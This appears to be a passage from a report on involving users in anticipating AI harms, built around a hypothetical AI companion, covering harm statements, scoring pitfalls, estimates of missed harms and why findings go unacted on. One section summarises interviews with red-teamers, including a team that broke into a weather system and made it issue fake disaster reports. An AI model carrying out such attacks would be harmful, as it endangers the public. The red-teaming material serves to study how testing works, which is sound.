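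None of these studies compared simulated members of a group with real members of that group. Zhou and colleagues matched simulated roles with practitioners' risks, and Fröhling and colleagues compared agents that had attitudes with experts and laypeople. Researchers could ask both simulated and real teenage users what might go wrong with Salieri, then count the harms that only one group mentioned. That would test the knowledge reason for inviting real teenagers but not the rights reason, because Salieri wouldn't affect a language model's life, and a model can't consent for the people whose lives it would affect.

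Until someone runs that comparison, simulated answers are safest when used to find questions for real people. If a model writes that it deletes its messages every morning, Salieri's engineer can't learn from this whether anybody does, but he can ask at the next session. Lammons and colleagues similarly suggest that when people could speak about a question from experience, health researchers should ask at least one of them.

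This leaves AI with several jobs in a joint session:

| Stage | What AI can do | What the team should do |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Suggest roles by snowballing | Invite people in those roles, and count a role as empty if only a model has filled it |
| Silent writing | Translate or read text aloud for people who need it | Keep suggested harms out of sight |
| Discussion | Give short hints or find real incidents on request | Mark every note that came from AI |
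| Sorting | Group similar notes | Keep each person's wording and let unusual notes stand alone |
| Afterwards | Look for gaps from the viewpoint of absent people | Ask someone in that position before recording what they think |

Sorting risks into groups can hide the harm a session was meant to find. Govers and colleagues' tool had to put every risk into a group of 3 to 15. If one user wrote that she had a panic attack when Salieri went down, her note might end up under "reliability" with complaints about slow replies. An engineer who read only the headings would think he already knew about the problem.

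## Sorting, ranking and checking the list of harms

A half-day session might leave Salieri's team with sixty notes. Three describe outages in different words, one has only the word "memory" on it, and another is an accusation that the company is spying. An engineer who wasn't there couldn't do much with them. Someone has to merge the repeats, rewrite the vague notes and decide which harms to deal with first. A careless choice at any of these steps can lead the team to overlook a serious harm.

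### Writing harm statements

A *harm statement* is a sentence or two that identifies who could get hurt, by what failure and in which context. Developers often leave these details out when they write alone. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected about 460,000 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Only 64,116 cards had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections contained nothing substantial, usually because the developer had left the template unchanged.

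The other sections included entries such as "makes mistakes" and "generates confusion." The entry for one video generator was "outputs realistic faces," which nobody could sensibly score because it could lead to a romance scam, a faked political speech or a harmless birthday video. Rao and colleagues argue that a risk description should at least specify the situation and context, because otherwise a single entry can cover many harms of different severity and likelihood.

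Salieri's team could rewrite its notes like this:

| Note | Harm statement |
|---|---|
| "Outage!!" | If Salieri goes down at night, a user who relies on it to calm down may panic and have nobody else to contact. |
| "Memory" | If a user tells Salieri about his sister's divorce, her husband's lawyer may obtain the conversation, although she never used the product. |
| "I delete my chats" | If a user deletes her messages every morning, the safeguard may never see enough signs of distress to suggest a helpline, and she may get worse unnoticed. |

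The people who wrote the notes should check the new wording.

Two notes belong together if they describe the same failure hurting the same kind of person in the same context, so a panic attack during an outage stays separate from complaints about slow replies. The team should also keep the original notes and record which session each came from, because it will need that record to estimate how many harms it has missed.

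Removing notes is riskier than merging them. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes a public exercise whose organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and statements they couldn't act on, such as one that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL." That made sense for an exercise meant to inform tests of existing models. But if someone at a Salieri session writes "don't sell this to children," the note should stay, because the company can still decide not to.

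### Helping users write reports

Users also need help to write in this way. While designing *WeAudit*, a website where people look for harms in an image generator, researchers watched 11 users try to explain what was wrong with the generator's pictures. All of them had trouble saying which part of a picture was harmful and why. Seven developers told the researchers that they needed to know what users had seen, why users thought it was harmful, and to whom.

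The site's report form therefore asks those questions, then asks what would be different if someone fixed the problem. The developers didn't necessarily plan to follow the user's suggestion, but it often clarified what the user objected to. For example, "Salieri should forget my mother" and "Salieri should wait until I mention my mother" describe different problems, even if both users first wrote "upsetting memories."

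In the main study of *WeAudit*, 45 students at a US university tested the image generator Stable Diffusion and wrote 164 reports. One student saw nothing wrong with its pictures of "Pakistani people" until comparing them with its pictures of "Indian people," which were of much better quality. Ten practitioners who evaluate generative AI then looked at the reports in separate interviews, and all said the reports helped them understand the harms. The study didn't test whether the reports led anyone to fix a product.

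Dozens of the reports were still hard to interpret. The researchers suspect this was partly because the form didn't ask how someone would use the picture. Without knowing this, one student found it hard to say who would be harmed. A form for Salieri should therefore ask for the context of use as well as the failure and the person harmed.

The researchers also asked 84 crowd workers whether they could understand why each student considered a picture harmful. On average, about 80% could. For a few reports, most couldn't, although everyone on the research team could. The researchers think the students who wrote these reports may have belonged to groups with few members among the crowd workers. A team that discards notes because most people don't understand them may therefore lose the ones it most needed from users.

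### Scoring likelihood and severity

Teams commonly score each harm's likelihood and severity, for instance from 1 to 5, and multiply the two scores. If everyone agrees that slow replies are almost certain (5) but trivial (1), and that Salieri encouraging a user's suicide is very unlikely (1) but as bad as possible (5), both harms get the same score of 5.

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, explain why multiplying scores doesn't work for ranking failures. They studied a method in which a team maps a process, lists what could go wrong at each step, and multiplies scores for severity, probability and ease of detection. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning. On ten-point scales, 3 × 8 × 8 and 8 × 3 × 8 both come to 192, but raising severity (the first number) by one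 point adds 64 to the first product and only 24 to the second.

A team can keep its severity and likelihood scores separate and agree beforehand on a rule, such as reviewing any harm with a severity of 5, however unlikely it seems. It can also ask engineers to score how likely an update is, and people who have been through one to score how severe the effects are.

### How averages hide minorities

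Averaging scores can hide a harm even when no scores are multiplied. Suppose eight people score the severity of two harms. Harm A is an overnight update that changes Salieri's personality. Six people score it 1 and two score it 5, so its mean is (6 × 1 + 2 × 5) / 8 = 2. Harm B is Salieri mixing up the names of a user's friends. All eight score it 3, so its mean is 3. Harm A ranks lower, although two people gave it the worst possible score.

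| Method | Harm A | Harm B | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 3 | Hides the two high scores |
| Median | 1 | 3 | Hides them even more |
| Standard deviation, a measure of spread | 1.7 | 0 | Shows that people disagree, but not who or why |
| Share who scored it 5 | 25% | 0% | One careless answer counts for a lot in a small group |
| Mean for each affected group | 5 for people who have been through an update, 1 for the rest | 3 for both | Groups may contain only one or two people |
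| Written dissent | Two people explain their scores | None | Someone has to read it |

The row for affected groups assumes that the two high scores came from the only people who had been through such an update. The other six may have imagined how they themselves would feel. The facilitator could ask everyone to score the harm again for someone who talks to Salieri every day. If the six don't raise their scores, the disagreement is probably about values, and a calculation can't settle it. A matrix like ECHO's would at least keep the groups' answers separate.

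Barnett and colleagues reported both the average and the spread of responses when they asked US residents how to deal with AI's harms to the news. The proposal that news publishers should limit the use of AI in journalism had an average priority of 2.62 out of 3. Agreement with it averaged 5.54 out of 7, but the standard deviation was 2.22, so some people must have strongly disagreed. The researchers counted a standard deviation above 1.5 as low consensus because 1.5 was the average. With a threshold set this way, some proposals would count as disputed even if people mostly agreed on all of them. A team would do better to choose its threshold before seeing the scores.

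The people who scored a harm highest can write a dissent of two or three sentences, which the team keeps with the harm statement. A dissent shouldn't automatically move the harm to the top of the list, because then anyone could promote all their own worries and the ranking would soon be useless. But someone should look at the harm again before dropping it.

### Rankings by experts and by the public

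The choice of raters can matter as much as the scoring method. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the *Delphi method*, in which participants see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons after each round and can revise their own. The experts came from universities, industry, government and civil society, and each rated only those of the 24 risks they knew about. The researchers didn't recruit anyone as an ordinary user.

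Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five severity levels, from negligible to catastrophic, instead of choosing one score. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. This method revealed a difference that mean scores alone would have hidden. The five most severe risks had almost identical means, between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. But the average probability that experts gave to a catastrophe within five years, if nobody took further measures, was 12.8% for false information and 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, such as an AI's ability to deceive people or help make weapons.

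Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without further measures. With practical, affordable measures, they still gave five risks more than a 10% chance. These figures are expert opinion, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a good forecasting record do.

The study counted ratings of who was vulnerable and who was responsible as reaching consensus only if more than 60% of experts chose the median score and at least 90% were within one point of it. Harm A would fail this test because only six of the eight people, or 75%, were within one point of the median. In a group of eight, one person can prevent consensus, since seven out of eight is only 87.5%. The rule can therefore help a small team find disagreements, but it is a poor way to decide which harms to keep.

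In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project instead asked 1,000 members of the public, chosen to represent the US population, what they most wanted to ensure so that AI would be safe. Participants saw two statements at a time and picked the one they preferred, and the organisers ranked all 136 statements by their wins and losses. The organisers had written 92 of the statements and participants had added the other 44, including the top five.

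The winning statement was that people should fully understand AI systems, because relying too much on something they don't understand was "a huge concern." Statements about oversight, understanding and governance did better on average than statements about any particular kind of risk. Six participants later discussed their concerns with OpenAI. One worried that people would lose the ability to think critically, and her concern drew on her own use of ChatGPT, which OpenAI couldn't have learned from the ranking alone. She said, "I see myself falling into that same trap."

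Experts ranked overreliance and unsafe use only 20th of 24 risks by severity. But when all the experts chose the three risks that most concerned them, it came eighth, so its rank depended partly on the question. The two studies also took place more than two years apart, and the American statement combined overreliance with a lack of understanding, so the studies don't measure how far experts and the public disagree about the same risk.

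Neither ranking method would work for Salieri without changes. Nearly all of Salieri's harms would look minor on a scale that reserves its top level for something like a million deaths, so the team needs its own descriptions of each level, perhaps from a moment's annoyance to a death. Choosing between pairs of harms is easier, but it has the same weakness as averaging, because harm A would lose to harm B by six votes to two however strongly the two people felt.

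### Objections that don't fit a score

Some people object to a use of AI whatever its likely consequences. Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, surveyed 197 people on whether developers should build various AI systems. About half considered five systems that would do someone's job, such as a lawyer's or a telemarketer's. The others considered five for personal health, such as one that planned meals. All explained their answers and described what would change their minds.

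The researchers counted a yes as 1 and a no as −1. The average was 0.68 for the health systems, so about 84% of answers were yes, and 0.18 for the jobs, so about 59% were yes. An AI primary school teacher had the least support (about 38%), and an AI IT support specialist had about 83%.

Most people weighed costs against benefits. Others relied on a rule, such as "children need a human teacher." Rule-based reasoning appeared in 30% of the explanations about the AI teacher, more than for any other system. A lower probability of harm wouldn't necessarily satisfy someone who reasons this way. If a participant thinks a machine should never tell a grieving child that it loves her, scoring the harm 2 for likelihood and 4 for severity would leave out that objection. Salieri's team should record the objection separately and decide whether to accept the rule.

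Asking people what would change their minds also helps, because their answers can suggest a mitigation that a severity score wouldn't. Conditions about how well the system worked appeared in 53.3% of the answers, and conditions about its effects on society in 42.3%. One person would have accepted an AI that checked eligibility for government support if it only read and screened applications and didn't make the decisions.

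A language model sorted these explanations, and its agreement with human readers varied from moderate to almost perfect. The survey also can't show whether people opposed the AI teacher because of a rule or came up with the rule because they disliked the idea. The results depended on who took part. Frequent users of generative AI viewed the systems more favourably, while people who knew more about AI ethics and participants who weren't men viewed them less favourably.

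### Deciding who should act

Once the harms are ranked, someone still has to deal with each one. Barnett and colleagues asked laypeople to suggest actions and say who should take them. In their first survey, 40 people each read three stories about AI's harms to the news and suggested four pairs of action and actor for each story. The researchers merged similar suggestions and removed those that policy couldn't bring about, which left 228 pairs. In a second survey, 86 other people rated these pairs.

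| Who should act | Share of the 228 pairs | Share of the top five for each of ten harms |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 27% | 10% |
| Technology companies | 26% | 22% |
| News publishers | 21% | 36% |
| Schools | 9% | 18% |

Counting how often a suggestion comes up is a poor way to rank it. People thought of many things for the government to do but gave few of them the highest priority. Conversely, the first survey produced only one suggestion that technology companies should get users' consent before training personalisation algorithms on their data. In the second survey, this was among the top priorities for preventing a loss of control, with average agreement of 6.24 out of 7.

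The removed suggestions included some for families, such as talking about the news together. A government might not be able to use that idea, but Salieri's makers could include it in a guide for parents. The surveys covered news rather than companions, and the participants weren't a representative sample, so the percentages don't show whom Salieri's users would hold responsible.

The experts in the Delphi study assigned the most responsibility to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI. They considered users and other affected people the most vulnerable, but no more than moderately responsible for most risks. Saeri and colleagues warn that if many organisations share responsibility for a risk, none may take that responsibility. One named employee should therefore be responsible for each of Salieri's harm statements, even if a school or regulator also needs to help.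 Naming an employee does not ensure that their manager gives them the time and authority to act.

### Estimating how many harms are missing

Even a carefully ranked list may be missing many harms. Ecologists have a similar problem when they want to know how many fish live in a lake. Using a method called *capture-recapture*, they catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch. If most of the second batch already have marks, the lake probably doesn't hold many more fish. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) notes that software engineers adapted this method to estimate how many faults remain in a program after several inspectors have checked it.

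Salieri's team could hold two separate sessions with similar groups and count how many harms both find. The usual estimate of the total, *N*, is:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of harms found in each session, and *m* is the number found in both. If the sessions find 40 and 30 harms with 12 in common, the estimated total is 41 × 31 / 13 − 1, or about 97. The team has found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 harms, so about 39 are missing.

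The second session found 30 harms, including 12 of the first session's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the harms there are, the total is about 100. The 1s added in the formula correct for a bias in small samples and bring the estimate down to 97. The estimate is still very uncertain, and the standard formula for its error gives a 95% range of roughly 65 to 129.

The reasoning assumes that every harm is equally easy to find, but nearly every group will mention invented facts, while few will think of someone who deletes her messages. Suppose there are 100 harms, of which 30 are obvious and 70 are obscure. Each of the two sessions has a 90% chance of finding any obvious harm and a 10% chance of finding any obscure one. On average, each session will find 34 harms, and 25 of them will appear in both. The formula gives a total of about 46. The team will have seen 43 harms, so it will conclude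 that it missed three when it missed 57.

For this reason, the estimate is usually too low. The overlap consists mostly of obvious harms, which makes the sessions look more thorough than they were. *Reliability of Different Mark-Recapture Methods for Population Size Estimation* reports that methods that allow for such differences usually do better on animal populations of known size. But in the paper's own tests, almost all the methods gave estimates that were too low at first.

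The sessions can also influence each other. If a facilitator shows both groups the same failure cards, the groups will list more of the same harms, which lowers the estimate further. *Laboratory capacity of Greek hospitals for diagnosis of salmonellosis* warns of the same problem when two records of an illness tend to include the same patients.

The formula can also overestimate the total if the sessions tend to find different harms. Users might find 40 harms and practitioners 30, with only four in common because one group talked about loneliness and the other about data. The formula would then give a total of about 253, much of which could reflect the groups' different interests. Mixed groups therefore suit this calculation better than one session of users and one of practitioners.

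Sorting mistakes also affect the estimate. If the team misses four of the 12 matches in the first example because people used different words for the same harm, the estimate rises from 97 to about 140.

More sessions help. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because with only two it's impossible to tell whether they depend on each other. With several sessions, a team can also estimate the minimum number of harms it has probably missed. *STADS* (2018), which applies methods for counting species to software testing, estimates this minimum as about Q₁² / (2Q₂), where Q₁ is the number of things found exactly once and Q₂ the number found exactly twice. If the number of sessions, *t*, is small, the team should multiply the result by (t − 1) / t. For example, if 30 harms came up in only one of five sessions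 and 15 came up in exactly two, the team has probably missed at least about 24 more.

These formulas are most useful for deciding whether to hold another session, but they cannot identify the missing harms. If the last session mostly repeated harms from earlier ones, the team could invite different people, since the same kinds of participants may keep missing the same harms.

### Checking forecasts against what happened

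Experts who rate a harm 4 out of 5 for plausibility are saying only that they can imagine it, and it may never happen. Testing how well a list forecasts harms requires comparing it with what happened.

Shebl and colleagues had two teams of hospital staff in England list what could go wrong when patients received either of two antibiotics. They compared the lists with 22 reported incidents. The teams had thought of the type of failure behind 13 of them (59%). Seven of the other nine involved missed doses, which were the most common problem in the incident reports but absent from both teams' lists. Missed doses may have been too ordinary to come to mind. No patients took part, though a patient might well notice a missed dose.

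The teams' scores also matched the incident reports poorly. The teams rated the severity of most failures at 5 to 7 out of 10, while the staff who reported the actual incidents recorded minor harm or none. The correlations between the two sets of scores were positive but not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so few incidents. This wasn't a true test of prediction, because the incidents came from the three years up to January 2009 and the teams met in 2009. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* reports a similar result for lung radiotherapy, where the hospital's list had missed 13 of 38 incidents.

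Rao and colleagues made a broader comparison for AI, covering the kinds of risk that developers described on model cards, the kinds that researchers described in a large collection of published risks, and 869 recorded incidents.

| Kind of risk or harm | Developers | Researchers | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, including fraud | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
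| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote much less about malicious use than its share of incidents would suggest. This supports the idea that practitioners working alone neglect what people do with a system. But the comparison uses shares of each list and doesn't check particular forecasts against what later happened to the same product. It also includes no lists written by end-users. The developers' figures include duplicates, and 96% of the risk sections were exact copies of others, so a few widely copied paragraphs could have a large effect.

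In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) checked whether companies disclosed risks before related AI incidents occurred. Companies listed on US stock markets must tell investors about important risks, so the researchers compared 1,901 incidents with the disclosures of the companies involved. In 45% of cases, at least one of the companies had already mentioned that type of risk. In 50%, none mentioned it before the incident or in the next report.

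Companies had previously disclosed the relevant risk for 62% of system failures, but for only 1% of harms to society such as disinformation, surveillance and the concentration of power. Chance can't explain the low figure, because when the researchers randomly shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents, 29% of the harms to society matched an earlier disclosure. The purpose of the disclosures probably explains it. Companies have to disclose what matters to investors, so they may have foreseen a harm to the public but left it out because it wouldn't cost them much. The study therefore tests what companies were willing to disclose, which may be much less than their staff could imagine. The matching was also generous, because a company only had to have mentioned the same broad type of risk, out of 24.

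Richards and colleagues pointed out that records of incidents favour newsworthy events. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that such records also underrepresent harms that are private or widely accepted as normal. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) says that its 499 incidents probably don't represent the scope or frequency of real harms. A forecast can also look wrong because it helped prevent the harm. For example, the panic attacks may never happen if the company reads about them and keeps a backup running.

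None of these studies checked the list from a joint session against what happened after the product's release. A company could do this fairly cheaply. It would date the list before release and record which mitigations it adopted. A year later, it would collect complaints and usage data, interview users, including some who had left, and ask people who hadn't seen the list to describe the harms they found in this material. It could then count how many of these harms were on the list, how many were missing from it, and how many listed harms hadn't appeared. To learn whether including users had made a difference, it would also need a list that practitioners had made without them.

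The list can keep changing after that. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* describes a hospital system that links incident reports to the original list of possible failures. If Salieri's support staff had such a link, a complaint from someone who had deleted her messages could go straight to the engineer responsible for the safeguard. A complaint that matched nothing on the list could become a new harm statement.

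## Whether the findings change the system

Suppose Salieri's team has finished its list of harms. One is that the safeguard resets whenever a user deletes her messages. An engineer could probably fix that in a week by keeping a count of warning signs after the messages are gone, provided users know about it. Another is that people who talk to Salieri every night lose touch with their friends. Salieri could encourage them to log off, but some would then cancel their subscriptions. An engineer can't accept that loss on the company's behalf, so someone more senior has to decide, and that person probably wasn't at the session.

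### Whom companies consult, and when

Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared the goals for participation in official guidance with what practitioners do. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including governments, United Nations bodies and campaign groups, but excluded guidance written by companies. They then surveyed 130 practitioners, each about one AI system they had worked on, and interviewed ten of them. They didn't ask end-users or affected non-users about their experience of participation.

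The documents gave five main reasons for involving people. The last column below is the researchers' own estimate of how far companies' current practices can deliver each benefit.

| Hoped-for benefit | Organisations that mention it | Contribution of current practice |
|---|---|---|
| Giving affected people more power over decisions | 26 of 29 | Very low |
| Understanding the setting where people will use the system | 26 | Medium, but for few groups |
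| Anticipating risks | 22 | Medium, but for few groups |
| Public understanding and trust | 16 | Very low |
| Public scrutiny and monitoring | 15 | Low, and for few groups |

The "few groups" are mainly customers and users. In the survey, 58% of practitioners had involved typical end-users and 23% had involved outside experts in the subject. Only 11% had involved affected non-users, although 32% said their system affected such people. Similarly, 4% had involved the general public, although 28% said their system affected it.

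The gap is wider than those percentages show, because some practitioners who involved non-users didn't think their system affected non-users. The published averages imply that about 42 practitioners said their system affected non-users, and that six of the 42 had involved any. Of the 37 or so who said it affected the public, three had involved members of the public.

Kallina and colleagues also tested whether practitioners were more likely to involve non-users if they expected the system to affect them. Of the practitioners who expected this, 14.3% involved non-users, compared with 9.1% of those who didn't. The difference is not statistically significant, but with so few cases, the true rate among those who expected an effect could plausibly be anywhere from 7 percentage points lower to 17 points higher than among the others. Most practitioners left out non-users even when they expected the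 system to affect them, but the survey doesn't show that practitioners ignore who is affected when they choose whom to consult.

The most common methods were prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%). Both usually happen after a company has decided what the product is for. Eight of the ten interviewees said most outside involvement came late. None had worked out a system's purpose together with its users or affected non-users, and nearly all said managers or a client had given them the purpose, though three had used outsiders' views to check whether it was worth pursuing.

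Participants in a late session can still find the problem with Salieri's safeguard, but that is a poor time to ask whether a company should sell AI companions to fifteen-year-olds.

The sample was narrow. Of the 130 practitioners, 82% were men, 84% lived in Europe, and 78% had worked on AI systems for three years or less. Nine of the ten interviewees were men, and six lived in the UK. The recruitment material mentioned stakeholder involvement, which probably attracted people who cared about it, so companies in general may consult even fewer people than the survey suggests. But the survey's figures could also be too low, because junior practitioners may not know about consultations run by other departments.

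### Why findings don't lead to changes

Practitioners consulted people mostly for commercial reasons. They wanted to understand people's needs (58%) or concerns (52%), make the product easier to use (48%) or meet customers' expectations (41%). Only 14% wanted to increase public trust, and 11% wanted to give affected people a say.

Kallina and colleagues count an interest in people's concerns as a commercial motive. This may be too strict, since a practitioner who chose that answer could have been thinking about harm. Commercial motives can also lead a company to prevent harm. If users panic when Salieri goes down, some will leave, so the company has a good reason to buy a backup server.

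The conflict arises when a harm is profitable. Eight of the ten interviewees said what they learned from outsiders could clash with their organisation's commercial interests. One, a technical employee of a large software company, had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group. He described management's attitude as "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers, we'll do a bit." Salieri's team could therefore mark which mitigations would lose the company money and report on those separately. If the company makes all the changes that help sales but rejects any that hurt them, the participants have given it useful product advice but had little influence over its decisions.

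Managers may also have committed to a plan before anyone consults users. If Salieri's head of product has promised investors a perfect memory, she won't welcome a user who says the memory frightens him. Seven interviewees said findings could contradict what managers or colleagues already believed about the product. The same technical employee reported pressure to "try and get the answers that we want." Nearly half the interviewees said it was hard to get colleagues to act on the findings.

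Legal risk can encourage a company to consult people about harms, but it can also discourage the company from documenting them. Among the practitioners surveyed, 28% consulted people partly to meet legal requirements, and those who did ranked this as one of their most important reasons. But the consultation may only involve asking an expert to confirm that a product is lawful. In 35% of cases, the legal team helped decide whom to involve. A company's lawyers may prefer not to have a list of harms, because a court could later treat it as evidence that the company knew about a danger and released the product anyway.

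### What happens to unwelcome test results

*Red teaming* means testing an AI model by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did this work or were closely involved in it, at companies, universities and government projects, but no end-users. Red teams have technical skills that most users lack, so their experience helps test the idea that companies ignore users' findings only because users don't understand the technology.

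Eleven interviewees described testing that began after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. Fixing a basic flaw at that stage could delay the launch. One tester's team broke into the back end of a weather-prediction system and paused its sensors. The team had also made the system produce fake disaster reports, which managers at first thought might be good publicity. When the managers realized how serious the problem was, they ordered the team to stop attacking the system. The developers defending it had no way to fix the flaw.

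Another tester said his boss had hinted on the fifth day that the defenders should win because it would "avoid a lot of potential trouble later on." The defenders often had more people and more authority. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. Four users at a Salieri session could be in a similar position if they had to persuade the whole engineering department.

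Some organisations tested only what regulators would check. One expert received a list of four to five thousand sensitive words and wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat any of them. This test wouldn't catch a chatbot that gives an elderly person the wrong evacuation advice without using a listed word. An engineer at an online shop said her company didn't want to be the worst in the industry on safety, but "we'll aim to be the second least" compliant. She thought that being the safest would make the product worse for customers, and that being second worst would be enough to avoid attention.

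Ren and colleagues also found a reason to involve outsiders. Testers who worked closely with the developers knew how the developers had trained the model, and tended to look for faults in predictable places. Few testers used research on actual users, and testers gave vague answers when the researchers asked whom they were trying to protect. One company recruited users for its tests, but chose aggressive ones to act as attackers. Such users might be good at making Salieri insult someone, but may not know what it is like to depend on it.

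The interviews show that even a technically convincing demonstration may not be enough to change a product if the people who receive it want to release on time. We can't tell from them how often managers suppress findings, especially in other countries. More than half the interviewees had less than a year's experience of red teaming, and only two were women.

Governments have similar difficulties, even though they don't sell subscriptions. Connected by Data's *Demand and delivery of public engagement on data and AI* (2026) reports interviews with eight British civil servants and participation specialists, who could begin by discussing a hypothetical case to help them speak more freely. Most described a fear of opening their work to public and media scrutiny. They also said that engagement needed funding and other support from senior officials. Removing the profit motive therefore wouldn't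 by itself make an organisation eager to hear about harms.

### The charge that participation is a cover

Critics of participation argue that consulting people can make an organisation look accountable while its decisions stay the same, which they call *participation washing*. Mona Sloane and co-authors make this argument in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. According to Ullstein, Jarvers and colleagues in *Participatory AI and the EU AI Act*, Sloane and her co-authors distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice, and warn that some forms exploit the people who take part.

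If Salieri's makers have already decided to launch in March, they could hold a session in February, post photographs of it on their website and launch as planned. Even an honest facilitator would have helped them claim that they designed the product with teenagers. The session might still have improved the list of harms, but the claim would mislead parents about who made the decisions.

Sherry Arnstein's *ladder of citizen participation* helps to distinguish these cases. She described it in 1969, based on disputes over public policy in the United States. Its eight rungs range from no real participation to full control. The examples below apply it to the way Salieri handles updates.

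| Level | Rung | What Salieri's makers might do |
|---|---|---|
| No participation | Manipulation | Appoint two users to a board and use their names to advertise a decision already made |
| | Therapy | Hold a session to teach users not to get upset about updates |
| Tokenism | Informing | Email users a week before each update |
| | Consultation | Ask users what they think, without promising to act on it |
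| | Placation | Give users two of the ten votes on a committee |
| Citizen power | Partnership | Agree on the rules for updates with a users' association |
| | Delegated power | Let the association decide how long the old personality stays available |
| | Citizen control | Let users own and run the service |

Most sessions for anticipating harms would reach the ladder's consultation rung at best. Eric Corbett and co-authors used the ladder to classify recent academic projects. Kallina and colleagues report that most of these projects, like those Delgado and colleagues reviewed, gave outsiders little say in the main decisions.

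The ladder can make consultation sound worse than it is. The International Association for Public Participation, a professional body, uses a similar scale, from informing people to empowering them, but treats every level as potentially appropriate. A company that wants to know whether a warning is readable can ask users to read it without giving them a vote. The ladder is most useful for checking what a company claims. If a company says users "shaped" Salieri, it should be able to name a decision they changed.

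Another criticism is that companies can use participation to take things from people. Salieri's users supply painful stories, ideas and free testing, and the company gets a better product to sell back to them. Abeba Birhane and co-authors distinguish three possible aims of participation: improving an algorithm's performance, improving the process of making it, and exploring questions together. If a company pursues only the first, the community may gain nothing but a more accurate product it never asked for.

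Paying participants for their time, which the half-day agenda includes, answers part of this objection. At the National Academies workshop, Brent Hecht of Microsoft and Northwestern University went further and suggested that AI companies share profits with the people whose data they use. But neither kind of payment addresses whether the product should exist, and a community that objects to a surveillance system may not want a share of its profits.

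### When the model belongs to somebody else

Participatory design developed in workplaces where workers, managers and machines were all on one site. Many AI products now depend on a general-purpose model that another company built for millions of people with very different needs. Ullstein and colleagues note that the scale of commercial AI requires new approaches to participation. Kallina and colleagues leave open how participation should work when nobody knows all the uses of a model, or when its supplier has no contact with the people it affects.

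Suppose Salieri runs on such a model. Its users ask for six months' warning before its personality changes, and the company agrees. Then the supplier announces it will retire the model in six weeks. The users persuaded the company they met with, but the company can't keep its promise. The supplier couldn't have held a session with every community that might one day use a product built on its model.

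A partial answer is to divide the decisions between the supplier and Salieri's makers. The supplier can ask a broad public about general behaviour, such as when a model should mention that it isn't human, while Salieri's makers ask their own users about memory and updates. Salieri's makers can then try to get what they want to promise users, such as a minimum notice period, written into their contract with the supplier. If the supplier refuses, they at least know not to make the promise.

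EU law already contains a limited version of this. The 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the law. The duty covers only high-risk systems and the help needed for legal compliance, so it wouldn't give Salieri's users six months' notice.

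### Giving participants more influence

Many critics want participation to start earlier and carry more authority. Tawanna Dillahunt told the National Academies workshop that she had moved from traditional participatory design to a form in which community members share decisions from the start. *Co-Producing AI* proposes a five-stage process in which citizens would take part at every stage, from defining the problem to maintaining the system. At the first stage, they would help write the problem statement and the first list of risks. Communities would also have a veto.

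The proposal came from a literature review and the Montréal workshops. One participant said that monthly meetings would be possible only if the budget covered childcare and travel. Nobody has yet shown that a company can follow all five stages and still finish a product, or that the product causes less harm than one made through an ordinary process.

Involving users early also has a practical drawback, because people may have trouble imagining what a companion will be like before a prototype exists. Salieri's makers could meet users twice, first to discuss whether and for whom to build it, and again when there is something to try. The first meeting should happen before anyone has promised a launch date.

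Publishing a response to each finding would make it harder to use a session as a cover. The company would state what it decided, why, and when it would look at the question again. Salieri's first few responses might look like this:

| Finding | Decision | Published reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting messages resets the safeguard | Change before release | The safeguard will keep a count of warning signs, but not the messages, for 30 days. Users can read about this in the settings. |
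| Updates can feel like a death | Change in part | The old personality will stay available for three months. Keeping it forever would cost too much. |
| Nightly users lose touch with friends | Test first | A trial will compare two kinds of reminder to log off. The company will publish the result in June. |
| Don't sell this to children | Refuse | The company believes that teenagers benefit, and will publish its evidence. |

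The refusal in the last row is as useful as the acceptances because the company gives a reason that parents, journalists and regulators can dispute. They can't do that when a company only thanks people for "valuable feedback". But publication adds to the legal and reputational risk, so managers may press the facilitator to leave out the worst findings. Agreeing on the format before the session and giving participants a copy of the full list would make this harder.

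Before the session, the company can also write down what it plans to do about memory, updates and age limits, so that anyone can later compare those plans with what it did. Without this record, it could present a decision it had already made as a response to users. The comparison still wouldn't prove that the session caused every change, because a newspaper report or a lost lawsuit could also have led the company to change its plans.

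The power to stop or delay a release would matter most for harms the company profits from. But it isn't clear who should hold that power. Users picked by the company can't speak for everyone else, and four people could block a product that thousands would find helpful.

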